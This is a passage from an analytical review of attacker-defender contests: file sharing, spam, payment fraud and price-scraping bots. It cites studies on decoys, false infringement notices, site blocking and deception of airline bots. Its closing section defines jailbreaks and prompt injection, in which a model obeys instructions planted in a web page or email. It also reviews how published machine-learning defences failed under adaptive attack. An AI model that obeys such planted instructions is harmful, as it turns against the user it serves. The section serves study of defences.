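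BitTorrent, first released in 2001, has no built-in search. To share a film, a user publishes a small "torrent" file that contains a checksum (a short code computed from the data) for each piece of the film. Downloaders swap pieces directly, and each program favours those that upload to it in return. This makes large, popular files download quickly and discourages free riding, which had left a tiny fraction of Gnutella's users supplying most of its files.

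People need a website such as The Pirate Bay to find torrents, and at first they also needed a server, called a tracker, to tell them who else was sharing. Enforcers could target both. From 2005, BitTorrent programs could work without trackers by spreading the list of participants across the participants' own computers. Finding others this way can take longer, and people sharing a file can still see each other's network addresses.

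File-hosting sites, or cyberlockers, removed that risk for downloaders, who fetch a file from a company's server and upload nothing. But the files were again stored centrally. When the US authorities closed the file host Megaupload in 2012, more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material went offline at once, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). Links to it on other sites stopped working. Those link sites held no files, so a new one was cheap to set up.

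Viewers of illegal streams do not need to keep a copy. A pirate broadcaster of live football needs a server to stay up only until the match ends and can rent another for the next one. Viewers accept the risk of malware and of the stream cutting out partway through.

Biddle and colleagues thought that the weakness of central services had spurred much of this innovation, and it probably did encourage people to decentralize the index. Other changes had causes besides enforcement. Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to distribute any large file cheaply, and faster connections drew people from downloading to streaming, including on legal services. These changes would probably have happened without any lawsuits, so they are at most partly co-evolution.

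### Decoys on Kazaa

Since the labels could not close Kazaa, they hired Overpeer and similar contractors to fill it with fake files. The contractors commonly inserted tens of seconds of noise into the middle of a new song or gave an old recording the title of a new one. People downloaded these fakes into their shared folders, and others copied them from there.

To measure the damage, Liang and colleagues built a program that could visit most of the supernodes within an hour, and searched for seven songs then in the charts. They classed a version as damaged if it would not play or if its length differed from the CD's by more than 10 percent. For two songs, they also listened to every version that passed this test and found that 7 to 8 percent of those were fakes too, so the table slightly understates the problem.

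| Song | Copies found | Damaged copies | Copies with a user rating | Damaged copies among those rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Band | 1,816,663 | 76.8% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Naughty Girl | 631,387 | 68.9% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Tipsy | 853,688 | 60.8% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Toxic | 650,529 | 51.7% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Where Is the Love? | 448,987 | 37.6% | 1.8% | 4% |
| Hey Ya | 734,108 | 36.9% | 1.8% | 21% |
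| Ocean Avenue | 174,106 | 19.0% | 1.5% | 7% |

Someone who picked copies of "My Band" at random would need an average of 1/(1 − 0.768), or about 4.3, downloads to get one that worked, compared with 1.2 for "Ocean Avenue." Accidents cannot explain this much damage, because three of five older hits had damage rates below 2 percent.

Liang and colleagues noticed that the songs with the most copies also had the most decoys, and suggested that the industry was protecting its most profitable releases. The pattern exists partly because every decoy counts as a copy. Without the damaged files, "My Band" had roughly 420,000 copies, fewer than "Hey Ya", which had 460,000.

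In *Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Christin, Weigend and Chuang (2005) measured how available files were on four networks and then used those data to simulate attacks. Even a small number of decoys could make a file seem much harder to find. Neither study measured whether frustrated users then bought the music.

Kazaa let its users rate files, but Liang and colleagues concluded that the ratings were largely useless. They believed that the decoy companies gave their own files good ratings and released new fakes before users could mark down the old ones. Their figures are more favorable to the ratings. Half of all copies of the song "Toxic" were damaged, but only 2 percent of the copies that users had rated good were damaged. The ratings failed mainly because fewer than 2 percent of copies were rated. In addition, about half the good ratings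 for the two most heavily attacked songs were false.

Users also posted the checksums of good copies on websites and message boards so that others could request those versions. This was laborious because one song could exist in almost 50,000 versions. A central list of good copies could also become a legal target. BitTorrent, like eDonkey, made the check automatic. Its programs discard any piece that does not match the checksum in the torrent, so a decoy maker cannot corrupt a good torrent and can only publish a fake one under a false name. Spotting fakes then fell to the index sites, where moderators and commenters could warn people about them.

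### Monitoring and false accusations

BitTorrent made it easy to see who was sharing files. Monitoring companies working for copyright holders could join the group sharing a film, record the network addresses in it, and send infringement notices to the internet providers for those addresses. Users responded with blocklists, which stop a program from connecting to addresses that supposedly belong to the monitors.

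Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy (2008), of the University of Washington, tested the accuracy of these notices in a paper subtitled *Why My Printer Received a DMCA Takedown Notice*. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is the American law behind the notices. Their software for studying BitTorrent contacted trackers and never uploaded or downloaded any of the shared files, but it attracted hundreds of complaints. Some monitors were evidently taking a tracker's list of participants as proof of file sharing, without checking that a listed computer had any part of the file.

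The researchers then showed that they could frame others. Some trackers let a program register an address other than its own, which has legitimate uses for people behind certain network equipment. The team registered the addresses of devices that could not have shared a film, and copyright notices arrived for printers and a wireless access point.

A person can also receive a false notice without anyone framing them. Many providers reassign addresses regularly, so a notice with an imprecise time can reach whoever had the address next. A monitor could avoid most of these mistakes by downloading a piece of the file from each suspect before accusing them, but that takes more time and bandwidth than copying a list of addresses. The team also found that blocklists missed many likely monitors, so they didn't protect users reliably.

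### Lawsuits, warnings and closures

The US record labels' trade body began suing individual file sharers in September 2003. Biddle and colleagues had expected this and thought it could work, because a few users supplied most of the files and anyone could look up their IP addresses. But users who fear a lawsuit can stop sharing files and keep downloading them.

Danaher and colleagues review studies of this and other measures. The table gives the main results, with their own findings for Britain.

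| Measure | Target | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publicised legal threats, United States | Users | Less sharing, but most files still available |
| Warning system, France | Users | Digital music sales up about 25% |
| Law making it easier to sue, Sweden | Users | Music sales up 36% for six months, then back to normal |
| Warning laws, six countries | Users | No increase in cinema revenue |
| Closure of Megaupload | Stored files | Digital revenue from Hollywood films up 6.5–8.5% |
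| Removal of pirated e-books | Stored files and search results | Sales of the affected titles up 15% |
| Closure of kino.to, Germany | Links | No increase in legal viewing, more use of other pirate sites |
| Block on The Pirate Bay, Netherlands | One site | No lasting fall in piracy |
| Blocks on 19 and then 53 sites, Britain | Many sites | Visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% among affected users |

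France passed its warning law in 2009. Users reported by rights holders could receive two warnings and then face a court, which could suspend their internet connection. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen (2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and found that French sales rose by about a quarter as the public became aware of the law. Sales rose more in heavily pirated genres such as rap, which makes an unrelated boom in French music buying a less likely explanation.

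Early gains may not last. In Sweden, sales fell back once enforcement became lax. The French system has lasted for more than 15 years. In June 2026 Masnick and Moody wrote in *piracy shield*, a collection of articles on the website Techdirt, that the system had cost taxpayers a fortune and never achieved any of its aims, and that a recent court ruling might end it. The sales study contradicts their claim that it never achieved any of its aims, but covers only the years when the law was new.

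Action against sites worked best when it removed the files themselves. Kino.to, a popular German streaming site, only linked to films stored elsewhere, and new link sites replaced it after it was closed in 2011. Megaupload stored the films itself, so replacing it meant uploading an enormous collection again. Two studies found that revenue from big films rose after it closed. One of them also found that smaller films earned less at the box office, perhaps because pirates had been recommending them to friends.

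### Blocking one site or many

British courts created a natural experiment by ordering internet providers to block pirate sites on three different scales. In 2012 the six largest providers, with 98 percent of the market, had to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. In November 2013 they had to block 19 more sites that offered video, and a year later another 53. The blocks did not remove any files from the internet.

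The blocks applied to nearly everyone in Britain, so Danaher and colleagues had no unblocked group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy and light users of the blocked sites, since a block affects people in proportion to how much they used the site. If blocks push people towards legal services, heavy users should increase their legal viewing more than light users. For the 2014 blocks, the researchers followed the browsing of 24,620 people from August 2014 to February 2015.

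Users showed no sign of moving to legal services after the Pirate Bay was blocked. The heaviest users' visits to the site fell from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Visits to sites selling VPNs, which can get round a block by routing a connection through another country, also rose. On these raw averages, the heaviest users replaced only about one in ten of their lost visits with visits to other torrent sites, but one visit can lead to many downloads or none.

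The larger waves had a different result. In 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88 percent, affected users visited paid streaming services 7 to 12 percent more, and more of them took out new subscriptions. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to search costs. If there are 20 pirate sites and each user knows three, chosen at random, blocking one site leaves everybody with at least two. Blocking ten leaves about 11 percent of users with none, and blocking 15 leaves 40 percent with none. Users with no familiar site left have to find and learn to trust a new one, and a legal subscription may be less trouble.

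This conclusion is weaker because both the number of blocked sites and the use of paid services grew between 2012 and 2014. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the 2012 block. By 2014, blocking even a single site might have sent some people to Netflix.

Second, the raw averages for 2014 show a less consistent pattern than the estimate. People who had hardly used the blocked sites went from 1.5 to 2.2 paid visits a month, which shows that legal streaming was growing fast even without the blocks. The 122 heaviest users went from 1.0 to 3.2. But people with 10 to 50 visits a month to the blocked sites went only from 2.6 to 3.1, a smaller rise than among people who had hardly used them. Unlike these averages, the model accounts for fixed differences between users, but its result may depend heavily on a few extreme cases.

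### Piracy Shield

British-style court orders are too slow for live sport, because a stream is worth little once the match is over. A 2023 Italian law lets copyright holders enter domain names and network addresses into a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, checks a request first.

The regulator does not publish the list of blocked addresses and domain names, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025) used a leaked copy for *90th Minute* and checked it against official and commercial lookup pages. By June 2025 copyright holders had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and about 42,650 domain names. They made two thirds of the blocking requests on Saturdays and Sundays.

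Blocking by IP address causes most of the wrongful blocks, because many websites can share one address. In February 2024 a block on a single Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. That October a copyright holder listed for blocking a domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services went down in Italy for several hours.

Smaller victims attract less attention. Sommese and colleagues found 510 working websites unconnected with streaming that were still wholly or partly blocked, including those of a car mechanic, a convent and an accountant. Blocks on 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of them. Many of the sites had probably taken over, or shared, an address that a streamer had used. The affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average.

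The count of 510 is a minimum, because the researchers included only sites they could open and classify. A law of October 2024 lets owners ask for a block to be lifted, but because the list is secret, they may not know about the block. The copyright holder benefits from each additional block and is legally responsible for its accuracy, but few victims can hold it to account.

Many blocked streaming sites seem to have moved to new addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domain names whose history the researchers could follow, 5,259 later pointed to a new address, and 4,039 pointed to at least one that was not on the blocklist. About a quarter of the blocked addresses were rented, which makes them easy to abandon. But websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons, and the study has no comparison group of unblocked streaming sites. The figures are consistent with evasion but do not measure how much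 of the movement was a response to blocking.

Italy's blocks have kept increasing, to more than 121,000 on domain names and 20,000 on addresses by October 2026, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). An earlier TorrentFreak article, *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts*, reported that the system had a limited effect on piracy rates.

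Enforcement has also spread to companies that help people get round the providers' blocks. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million, and a Rome court upheld the fine in July 2026. Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. French courts now direct blocking orders at VPNs, search engines and public DNS resolvers, which translate website names into addresses. But Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that Cloudflare blocks the sites on its delivery network but not in its resolver, and that a Paris court has refused the broadcaster Canal+'s request for penalties of €50,000 per site per day against the company.

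### Cox v. Sony

American copyright holders tried to pressure internet providers by suing them for damages. In 2013 and 2014 a monitoring company working for the record labels sent 163,148 infringement notices to Cox Communications, which had about six million subscribers (Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*). Even if each notice concerned a different subscriber, the notices covered fewer than 3 percent of them. The labels argued that Cox knew who the repeat infringers were and kept them connected.

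In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay the labels $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding.

Under the Court's rule, a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended its service to be used for copying. The labels could have proved that intent by showing that Cox either encouraged copying or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough (Mann, 2026, *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*). Grokster had failed this test, but Cox passed because it sold ordinary internet access and had repeatedly discouraged infringement.

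The ruling gives internet providers in the United States much less reason to act on infringement notices. They had acted on them partly because another law shields a provider from liability if, among other things, it has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but warned that the majority's rule would "eviscerate" this arrangement, since a provider that faces no liability does not need the shield (Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*). But the notices are accusations that no court has tested, and Piatek and colleagues had shown that they could be unreliable. A provider that cut off every household after a few notices would have disconnected some innocent people.

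### Legal services and the Darknet prediction

Biddle and colleagues predicted in 2002 that efficient file sharing would survive enforcement, at least for some users. As Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) summarised their argument, copy protection has to be perfect wherever people share files widely, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone. No protection is perfect, so the labels had to compete with the pirates on convenience and price. A locked file would sell worse than an unlocked one, because the buyer would be paying for something less useful than the free version.

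File sharing has survived. The tracking company MUSO counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites in 2024, roughly 6 percent fewer than the year before. But survival alone is a weak test of the prediction, which included no estimate of how much sharing would remain, so almost any amount would confirm it.

The advice to compete is easier to check. Worldwide revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster appeared. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, selling songs for 99 cents each, and removed copy protection from its whole music catalogue in 2009. Spotify, launched in 2008, offered millions of songs free with advertisements or for a monthly fee. By 2026 the American recorded music industry was worth $17.7 billion, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) found that Spotify reduced music piracy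 but also reduced sales of downloads.

What people still pirate also suggests that legal services mattered. MUSO counted about 97 billion visits for television in 2024 and only 14 billion for music. Enforcement has covered both, but one subscription gives access to nearly all recorded music, while television is divided among many services and live sport is expensive. The comparison is rough because a person may visit a site once for an album but many times for a series, and can also copy music from legal video sites.

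Enforcement and legal services probably helped each other. The gains in France and Britain went to iTunes and paid streaming services, so they depended on those services being available. In Sweden, sales fell back even though legal shops stayed open, which shows that enforcement also had an effect of its own.

Biddle and colleagues were wrong about the form piracy would take. They thought that central servers were poorly suited to illegal distribution, because the authorities could easily force the operator to stop, and that sharing might retreat to groups of friends if the global networks collapsed. Central servers came back, first as cyberlockers and then as streaming sites. Megaupload's closure supports their warning about a single point of failure, but many streaming operators avoid this weakness by renting servers and addresses they can lose without having to shut down.

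## What the four contests have in common and where they differ

In all four contests, defenders have to tolerate some unwanted access, because stricter blocking would also stop innocent people. How much they tolerate depends partly on who bears the loss from a mistake. A shop that blocks a real customer loses the sale, but when an Italian copyright holder blocks the wrong network address, the loss falls on someone uninvolved, such as a car mechanic whose website goes offline.

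The table compares the cases on this point and seven others. The figures apply only to the places and years in which they were measured, and the entries on speed and learning from failure are rough judgements.

| Case | Resource | Cost of one attempt | Harm of one success | Cost of a wrong block | What the seeking side learns from a failure | How fast each side can change | Is seeking lawful? | How things stand now |
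|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Readers' attention | Under a hundredth of a cent (rented botnet, 2008) | Usually a moment's irritation, sometimes a stolen password | A lost message that nobody may miss until too late | Whether a test message arrived | Senders: hours. Filters: hours at large services, a year or more between SpamAssassin's main releases | Fraud is not; rules on advertising vary by country | About 45% of email in 2025, little of it in large providers' inboxes |
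| Payment fraud | Money | A stolen card number, or months of conversation | £132 for an average British remote card fraud, far more for some scams | A refused purchase and an annoyed customer | At once, that a card or amount fails | Thieves: minutes to try another card, longer to learn a new scam. Banks: months for confirmed examples, years for new cards | No | British losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, with scams rising |
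| Shop-bots | Price information | One page request | A sale lost to a cheaper rival | A lost customer | That the shop has blocked it; false prices if it can check them | Bots: minutes. Merchants: minutes to block, years in court | Mostly, though courts disagree about automated access | Price feeds and paid listings, with a lawsuit over AI agents |
| File sharing | Copyrighted music and film | Minutes of downloading | At most one lost sale, but one upload can supply everyone | An innocent site blocked or household accused | Which site or file no longer works | Users: about as long as it takes to find another site. Copyright holders: 30 minutes in Italy, years in court | Not without permission | Music mostly on legal services; 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024 |

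Attackers can survive more failures when each attempt takes less money or work. The Storm botnet made one sale per 12 million messages and kept sending, while a romance fraudster may lose months of work when one victim becomes suspicious. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts could ruin the fraudster but hardly affect the spammer.

### Do arms races escalate without end?

Spam comes closest to an endless contest, since senders were hiding innocent words from readers in 2003 and still doing it in 2026, although repeating the same trick is not escalation. Spam's share of email has also fallen. *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) gives a share of 70 percent for 2013, and Kaspersky's figures are 56 percent for 2017 (reported by Bisson, 2018) and 45 percent for 2025. The share can fall because people send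 more legitimate mail, so these figures show only that spam did not crowd out everything else.

Shop-bots contradict the claim most clearly, because many merchants stopped fighting them and began to supply prices.

But a steady success rate does not prove that the two sides have stopped improving. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled animals whose running speeds can evolve without limit. The share of attacks that succeeded often settled at a middle value while the arms race went on. British card fraud may be similar, since thieves attempted more between 2016 and 2025 while banks stopped a larger share. Finding out whether a contest is escalating requires measuring both what each side spends and who wins, which studies of these four contests rarely do.

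### Do old methods vanish?

Card counterfeiting in Britain has nearly vanished. Cards still have chips, so a copied magnetic stripe remains useless at most terminals.

Spam filters are different because their developers delete old rules. Guerra and colleagues found a group of spam messages that had almost disappeared before 2002, probably because an earlier filter caught them. Even the best later filter detected only a third of them, apparently because developers had stopped bothering with messages that were now rare. By 2010 the group's share of spam had begun to rise slightly. Kaspersky likewise reports that a phishing scheme based on calendar invitations, first seen in the late 2010s, returned in 2025 and targeted office workers.

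In file sharing, central servers came back after Napster's defeat. A method seems to stay out of use only while the defence that stopped it remains in place. Dropping an old rule saves computing time and avoids some false positives, but it makes the old trick worth trying again.

### Does the seeking side always find a way?

When card networks put pressure on the banks of online pharmacies and pirated-software sellers, the pharmacies usually found another bank, but several of the software sellers closed. Users of The Pirate Bay went to other pirate sites when British courts blocked it alone, but some users took out legal subscriptions when the courts blocked 53 sites at once.

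Phishing shows why the claim can seem truer than it is. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 22.6 million visits to about 405,000 phishing pages. A small group of very successful campaigns accounted for 89 percent of the victims, so most campaigns achieved little even though phishing as a whole continued.

If "the seeking side" means anyone who wants the resource, a single success makes the claim true, however many others fail. A more useful question is how many people give up and how much the rest still get.

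### Does the side with more at stake adapt faster?

For years the programmers of file-sharing networks adapted faster than the record labels, although the labels stood to lose much of their income and a person who could not download a song lost very little. This contradicts the life-dinner principle of Dawkins and Krebs, which predicts that the side with more to lose will adapt faster.

Payment fraud gives the principle some support. British banks had little reason to stop scams while victims bore most of the losses. After the regulator made refunds compulsory, an independent evaluation found that its policies had reduced losses.

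Even in biology, the principle holds only under certain conditions. McLean and colleagues point out that prey usually outnumber predators. If there are ten rabbits for every fox, and each fox chases one rabbit a day, a rabbit has to run for its life only once every ten days on average, while a fox runs every day. Dawkins himself called this the rare-enemy effect. In the model, evolution puts more pressure on the prey than on the predators only if

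b < (a × p)² × (N_predators / N_prey) × (m_predators / m_prey).

Here a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, p is the share that succeed, N is the number of animals, and m is their death rate from causes unrelated to the hunt. The term b is how sharply a predator's risk of death rises when it catches too little. Suppose that a is 1, p is 0.5 and the two death rates are equal. With equal numbers of predators and prey, b must be below 0.25 for the prey to be under more pressure than the predators. With ten prey per predator, b must be below 0.025, so even a slight sensitivity to hunger puts the predators under more pressure.

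The rare-enemy effect may explain why fraud victims are so poorly prepared. A bank customer might get a call from a convincing impostor once in several years, while the impostor practises every day. The customer has more at stake in the call but much less experience.

A bank or mail provider can make up for this because it sees attacks on all its customers. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes the system Facebook used to block abuse in 2011. It lists this overall view and reports from users as Facebook's two advantages over its attackers. The comparison with evolution is still loose, because people can learn from others' experience and do not need to inherit a defence.

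### Do better classifiers decide the outcome?

The evidence that a better classifier helps defenders is strongest for spam. When Google gave Gmail's filter a better way of encoding misspelled words, the filter caught more spam and blocked less legitimate mail. In the other three contests, the largest changes came from outside the classifier, through chips in cards, refund rules, price feeds and cheap music subscriptions.

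Even when a classifier does the blocking, how soon it is deployed may matter more than how accurate it is. Stein and colleagues would rather have a filter with a 2 percent false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, the earlier filter would wrongly block 20 people and the later one 1,000.

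Defenders also preferred features that were expensive for attackers to change. A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing, but needs new computers to send it from different network addresses. Attackers responded by renting botnets and proxies, which disguise where a message comes from, so this defence raised their costs but did not end the contest. Facebook (2015) later described a similar approach for apps. It made developer accounts scarce and required extra verification because attackers abandon campaigns that lose money.

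### How the contests settled

Email users and card networks now tolerate a steady level of abuse, because eliminating it would block too many honest people.

Other contests moved elsewhere. Some payment fraud shifted from cards to bank transfers, and many pirates moved from downloads to streams.

Merchants and comparison sites were able to reach a commercial settlement because shop-bots brought customers and comparing prices was lawful. Such a settlement may not include everyone. According to Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, in *Scraping airlines bots*, authorised travel agencies pay airlines according to how often they collect fares. Others send bots to collect the same fares without paying, so the fee gives some agencies a reason to continue the contest.

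A legal substitute removed much of the motive for music piracy, because the owners could sell the same music people were copying. Banks have no such option, because thieves want money, which a bank cannot sell them. Advertising is a partial substitute for spam, but only for senders with legitimate products.

The outcome of the file-sharing contest can vary with the type of content. Music fans have a cheap substitute for piracy, while copyright holders in live football still block pirate streams every weekend.

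### Concealing methods

Fawcett suggested that defenders conceal their techniques, deceive attackers, or deploy new defences faster. Concealment seems to contradict a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give an economic argument for openness. Honest researchers and criminals both look for flaws in a system, and whoever finds one first either reports it or exploits it. If examining a secret system costs 5, and a flaw is worth 20 to a criminal and 4 to an honest researcher, only the criminal will look. If examining the system costs nothing, the researcher may look too and find the flaw first. Park and Park prove that criminals are more likely to find a flaw first in closed systems than in open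 ones, provided that there are enough potential searchers and at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free.

The result applies best to flaws that a company can repair, such as phones that broadcast their PINs without encryption. It applies less well to the words that a spam filter treats as innocent, because a filter maker can't repair that weakness permanently and few honest outsiders are looking for it.

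*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) explains Kerckhoffs's principle as the assumption that the attacker knows the type of system but not its secret. An ordinary filter has no separate secret, so anyone who knows its rules can predict its decisions. A randomised classifier does have a secret, which is the result of its next random draw.

How long concealment works depends on how easily attackers can test the defence. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that secrecy helps most against a first attack and much less against attackers who can easily probe again and again. Spammers can send themselves thousands of test messages, and thieves can try many stolen cards. By contrast, Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. A bank that silently watches a suspicious account reveals less than one that refuses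 a payment.

Secrecy helps copy protection least, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone. Italy keeps its list of blocked addresses secret, but this hides blocks from innocent website owners better than from pirates, who soon notice that they have lost their viewers.

### Deceiving the other side

Defenders use deception to keep attackers from learning that a defence has worked. Facebook let suspected phishers see their own messages but hid those messages from the intended victims, so the phishers had no obvious reason to change anything.

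Chiapponi and colleagues tested deception on bots that collected fares from an airline. The airline's anti-bot service already blocked close to 40 percent of about a million requests a day, but blocked bots came back in a new form within minutes. So the researchers built a copy of the booking site that could answer bots with false prices.

In the first trial, they sent a tenth of one bot's requests to the copy and planned to give true fares for three days before altering any. The bot disappeared after about two days. The copy had mistakenly returned fares for some badly formed searches that the real site would have rejected. The bot had been sending such searches, possibly to test whether the site was genuine.

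After fixing the flaw, the researchers chose a different bot, sent all its requests to the copy, and raised the fare by 5 percent in one out of ten answers. The bot kept collecting these fares for 53 days and disappeared only in March 2020, when the pandemic shut down travel to the airline's country.

The false fares raised the average price shown to the bot by only 0.5 percent, so they probably did its owner little harm. In earlier cases, bots given prices far from the real ones had left within minutes. Small differences can therefore go unnoticed, but the study does not show that differences large enough to hurt the owner would also go unnoticed. The airline still benefited, because it avoided the resource-intensive calculation of real fares and could study the bot.

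The record labels' decoys on Kazaa were much larger deceptions, and they worked only while users had no easy way to check a file. Deception also makes false positives worse. An honest customer whom an airline mistakes for a bot might pay too much, and a person whose messages Facebook silently hides cannot complain.

### Deploying faster

Stein and colleagues divide each round of a contest into four phases. First the attack spreads unnoticed, then the defender detects it and prepares a response, then the defence works, and finally the attacker notices and develops a new method. The defender wants to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. In one phishing attack on Facebook, each stolen account helped the attackers steal more, until the system detected the attack in the eighth hour and the volume of the attack began to fall.

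On the wider web, the average phishing attack that Oest and colleagues measured lasted 21 hours from first to last victim. Defenders detected it after nine hours, and browser warnings took another seven to reach their peak. On these averages, the warnings peaked when about three quarters of the attack was over. If defenders had been twice as fast, the warnings would have been at their peak for the last 13 hours instead of the last five, provided the attackers did not react.

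Other studies measure from an earlier point. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a phishing domain and its appearance on a blocklist. For legitimate domains that attackers had taken over, the median was 86 days. These longer times do not contradict the nine-hour figure, because attackers may register a domain long before they use it, and a hijacked domain may have been in legitimate use for years. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that defenders typically end a phishing attack within a day of the address appearing on a blocklist.

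Acting faster has limited value in the other contests. Retraining a bank's model daily would help little while confirmed examples of fraud arrive months late. Italy blocks websites quickly but without an independent check, so innocent sites get blocked too. If the airline bots had been blocked faster, their operators would only have learned sooner that they needed a new disguise. It therefore works better to combine Fawcett's suggestions by detecting an attack quickly and then responding in a way the attacker is slow to notice.

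### Weaknesses of the comparison

Fawcett chose his four cases because they looked like arms races, so they are poor evidence that such races are common. He would have had no reason to list a contest in which one side took a single step and the other gave up. Something like this happened in Germany, where many motorcycle thieves gave up after police began to fine riders without helmets. McLean and colleagues cite biologists who make a related objection to the arms-race idea, arguing that changes in predators and prey need not lead to escalation.

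The contests also overlap. Spam carries the phishing messages that steal card details, and the same hijacked computers can send spam and run price-collecting bots. Similar behaviour in two of the contests may come from the same people or tools, so it is not independent evidence of a common pattern.

Companies with a stake in the results supply much of the data. Security companies measure the spam they sell protection against, and banks estimate the fraud they have prevented. TechRadar's *Plane tickets are getting more expensive* quotes a warning that bots are overwhelming travel websites from a company that sells defences against them. Companies that supply the seeking side exaggerate too. Proxy services advertise millions of home network addresses for bots to use, but Chiapponi and colleagues estimated that the bots they studied drew on a pool 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

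The term "arms race" also fits almost any history after the fact, so it cannot predict what attackers will do next. If spammers change their methods, an observer can say that they adapted. If they don't, the observer can say that the filters have not yet forced them to, and if they stop sending spam, that the race has ended.

### What would count against the pattern

A fairer test would start with defences rather than famous contests. Researchers could list every new security measure that a group of banks, shops or websites introduced in one year, then record whether attackers responded to each. If most drew no response within, say, five years, Fawcett would be wrong that mutual adaptation "often" appears when intelligent parties compete for a resource.

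In spam, it would count against co-evolution if a filter left unchanged for ten years performed as well on new messages as on old ones, or if untargeted tricks declined as fast as targeted ones. In payment fraud, it would count against co-evolution if remote losses grew equally fast with and without chip cards.

The table also suggests how the unfinished contest over AI shopping agents may end. The agents bring customers, and comparing prices is lawful, so merchants and agent makers should eventually agree on terms, as merchants and comparison sites did. If most large shops still shut out agents in ten years, even though the agents would bring them profitable sales, then the conditions that seemed to explain the earlier settlement were probably not the important ones.

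## Attacks and defences in machine learning: what the comparison shows

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning took much of their understanding of the problem from spam. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues and the work of Lowd and Meek that followed it. They dispute the common belief that it began in 2014, after researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could fool the best image classifiers.

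An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, such as a photograph of a cat altered slightly so that a classifier labels it a dog. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and that the model follows as if it came from its user. The contested resource is the model's help in a jailbreak and control over the model's actions in a prompt injection.

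### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Biggio and Roli describe security as a reactive cycle. The attacker studies a system and designs an attack. The defender analyses the attack and repairs the system, usually by retraining the classifier on the new examples or giving it new features to check. The attacker then studies the repaired system.

The field's standard example is image spam. When spammers moved their text into pictures, filter makers blocked copies of known pictures and extracted the text from new ones. Spammers added random noise to the pictures to defeat both methods, and researchers then trained classifiers on the pictures' visual features. Image spam declined afterwards, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call the cause debatable. Pictures took longer to generate than text and more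 bandwidth to send, so spammers might have given them up anyway. As with the tricks that vanished from the SpamAssassin archive, the decline doesn't by itself show that the defences worked.

A defender who only reacts to attacks is always exposed to one that nobody has tried yet. In proactive defence, the designer simulates the most likely attacks before release, adds countermeasures and repeats the process on the new design. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, claim only that this delays each step in the cycle of attack and defence, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a weakness.

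Whether it is cheaper to prepare for attacks or to wait and repair the system afterwards depends on how much harm an attack does before the repair. Suppose that a defender can think of ten attacks, that attackers will use two of them, and that preparing for an attack or repairing the system after one costs 1. Preparing for all ten costs 10. Waiting costs 2 for the repairs, plus the harm done in the meantime. The total is 4 if each attack does harm worth 1, and 202 if each does harm worth 100. Biggio and Roli accept that reacting is sometimes the better choice. Spam is an obvious candidate, since one missed message usually does little harm.

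### Published defences under adaptive attack

A simulated attack is a useful test only if it is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Many defences have failed such tests. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by denying attackers useful gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output and therefore what to alter. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

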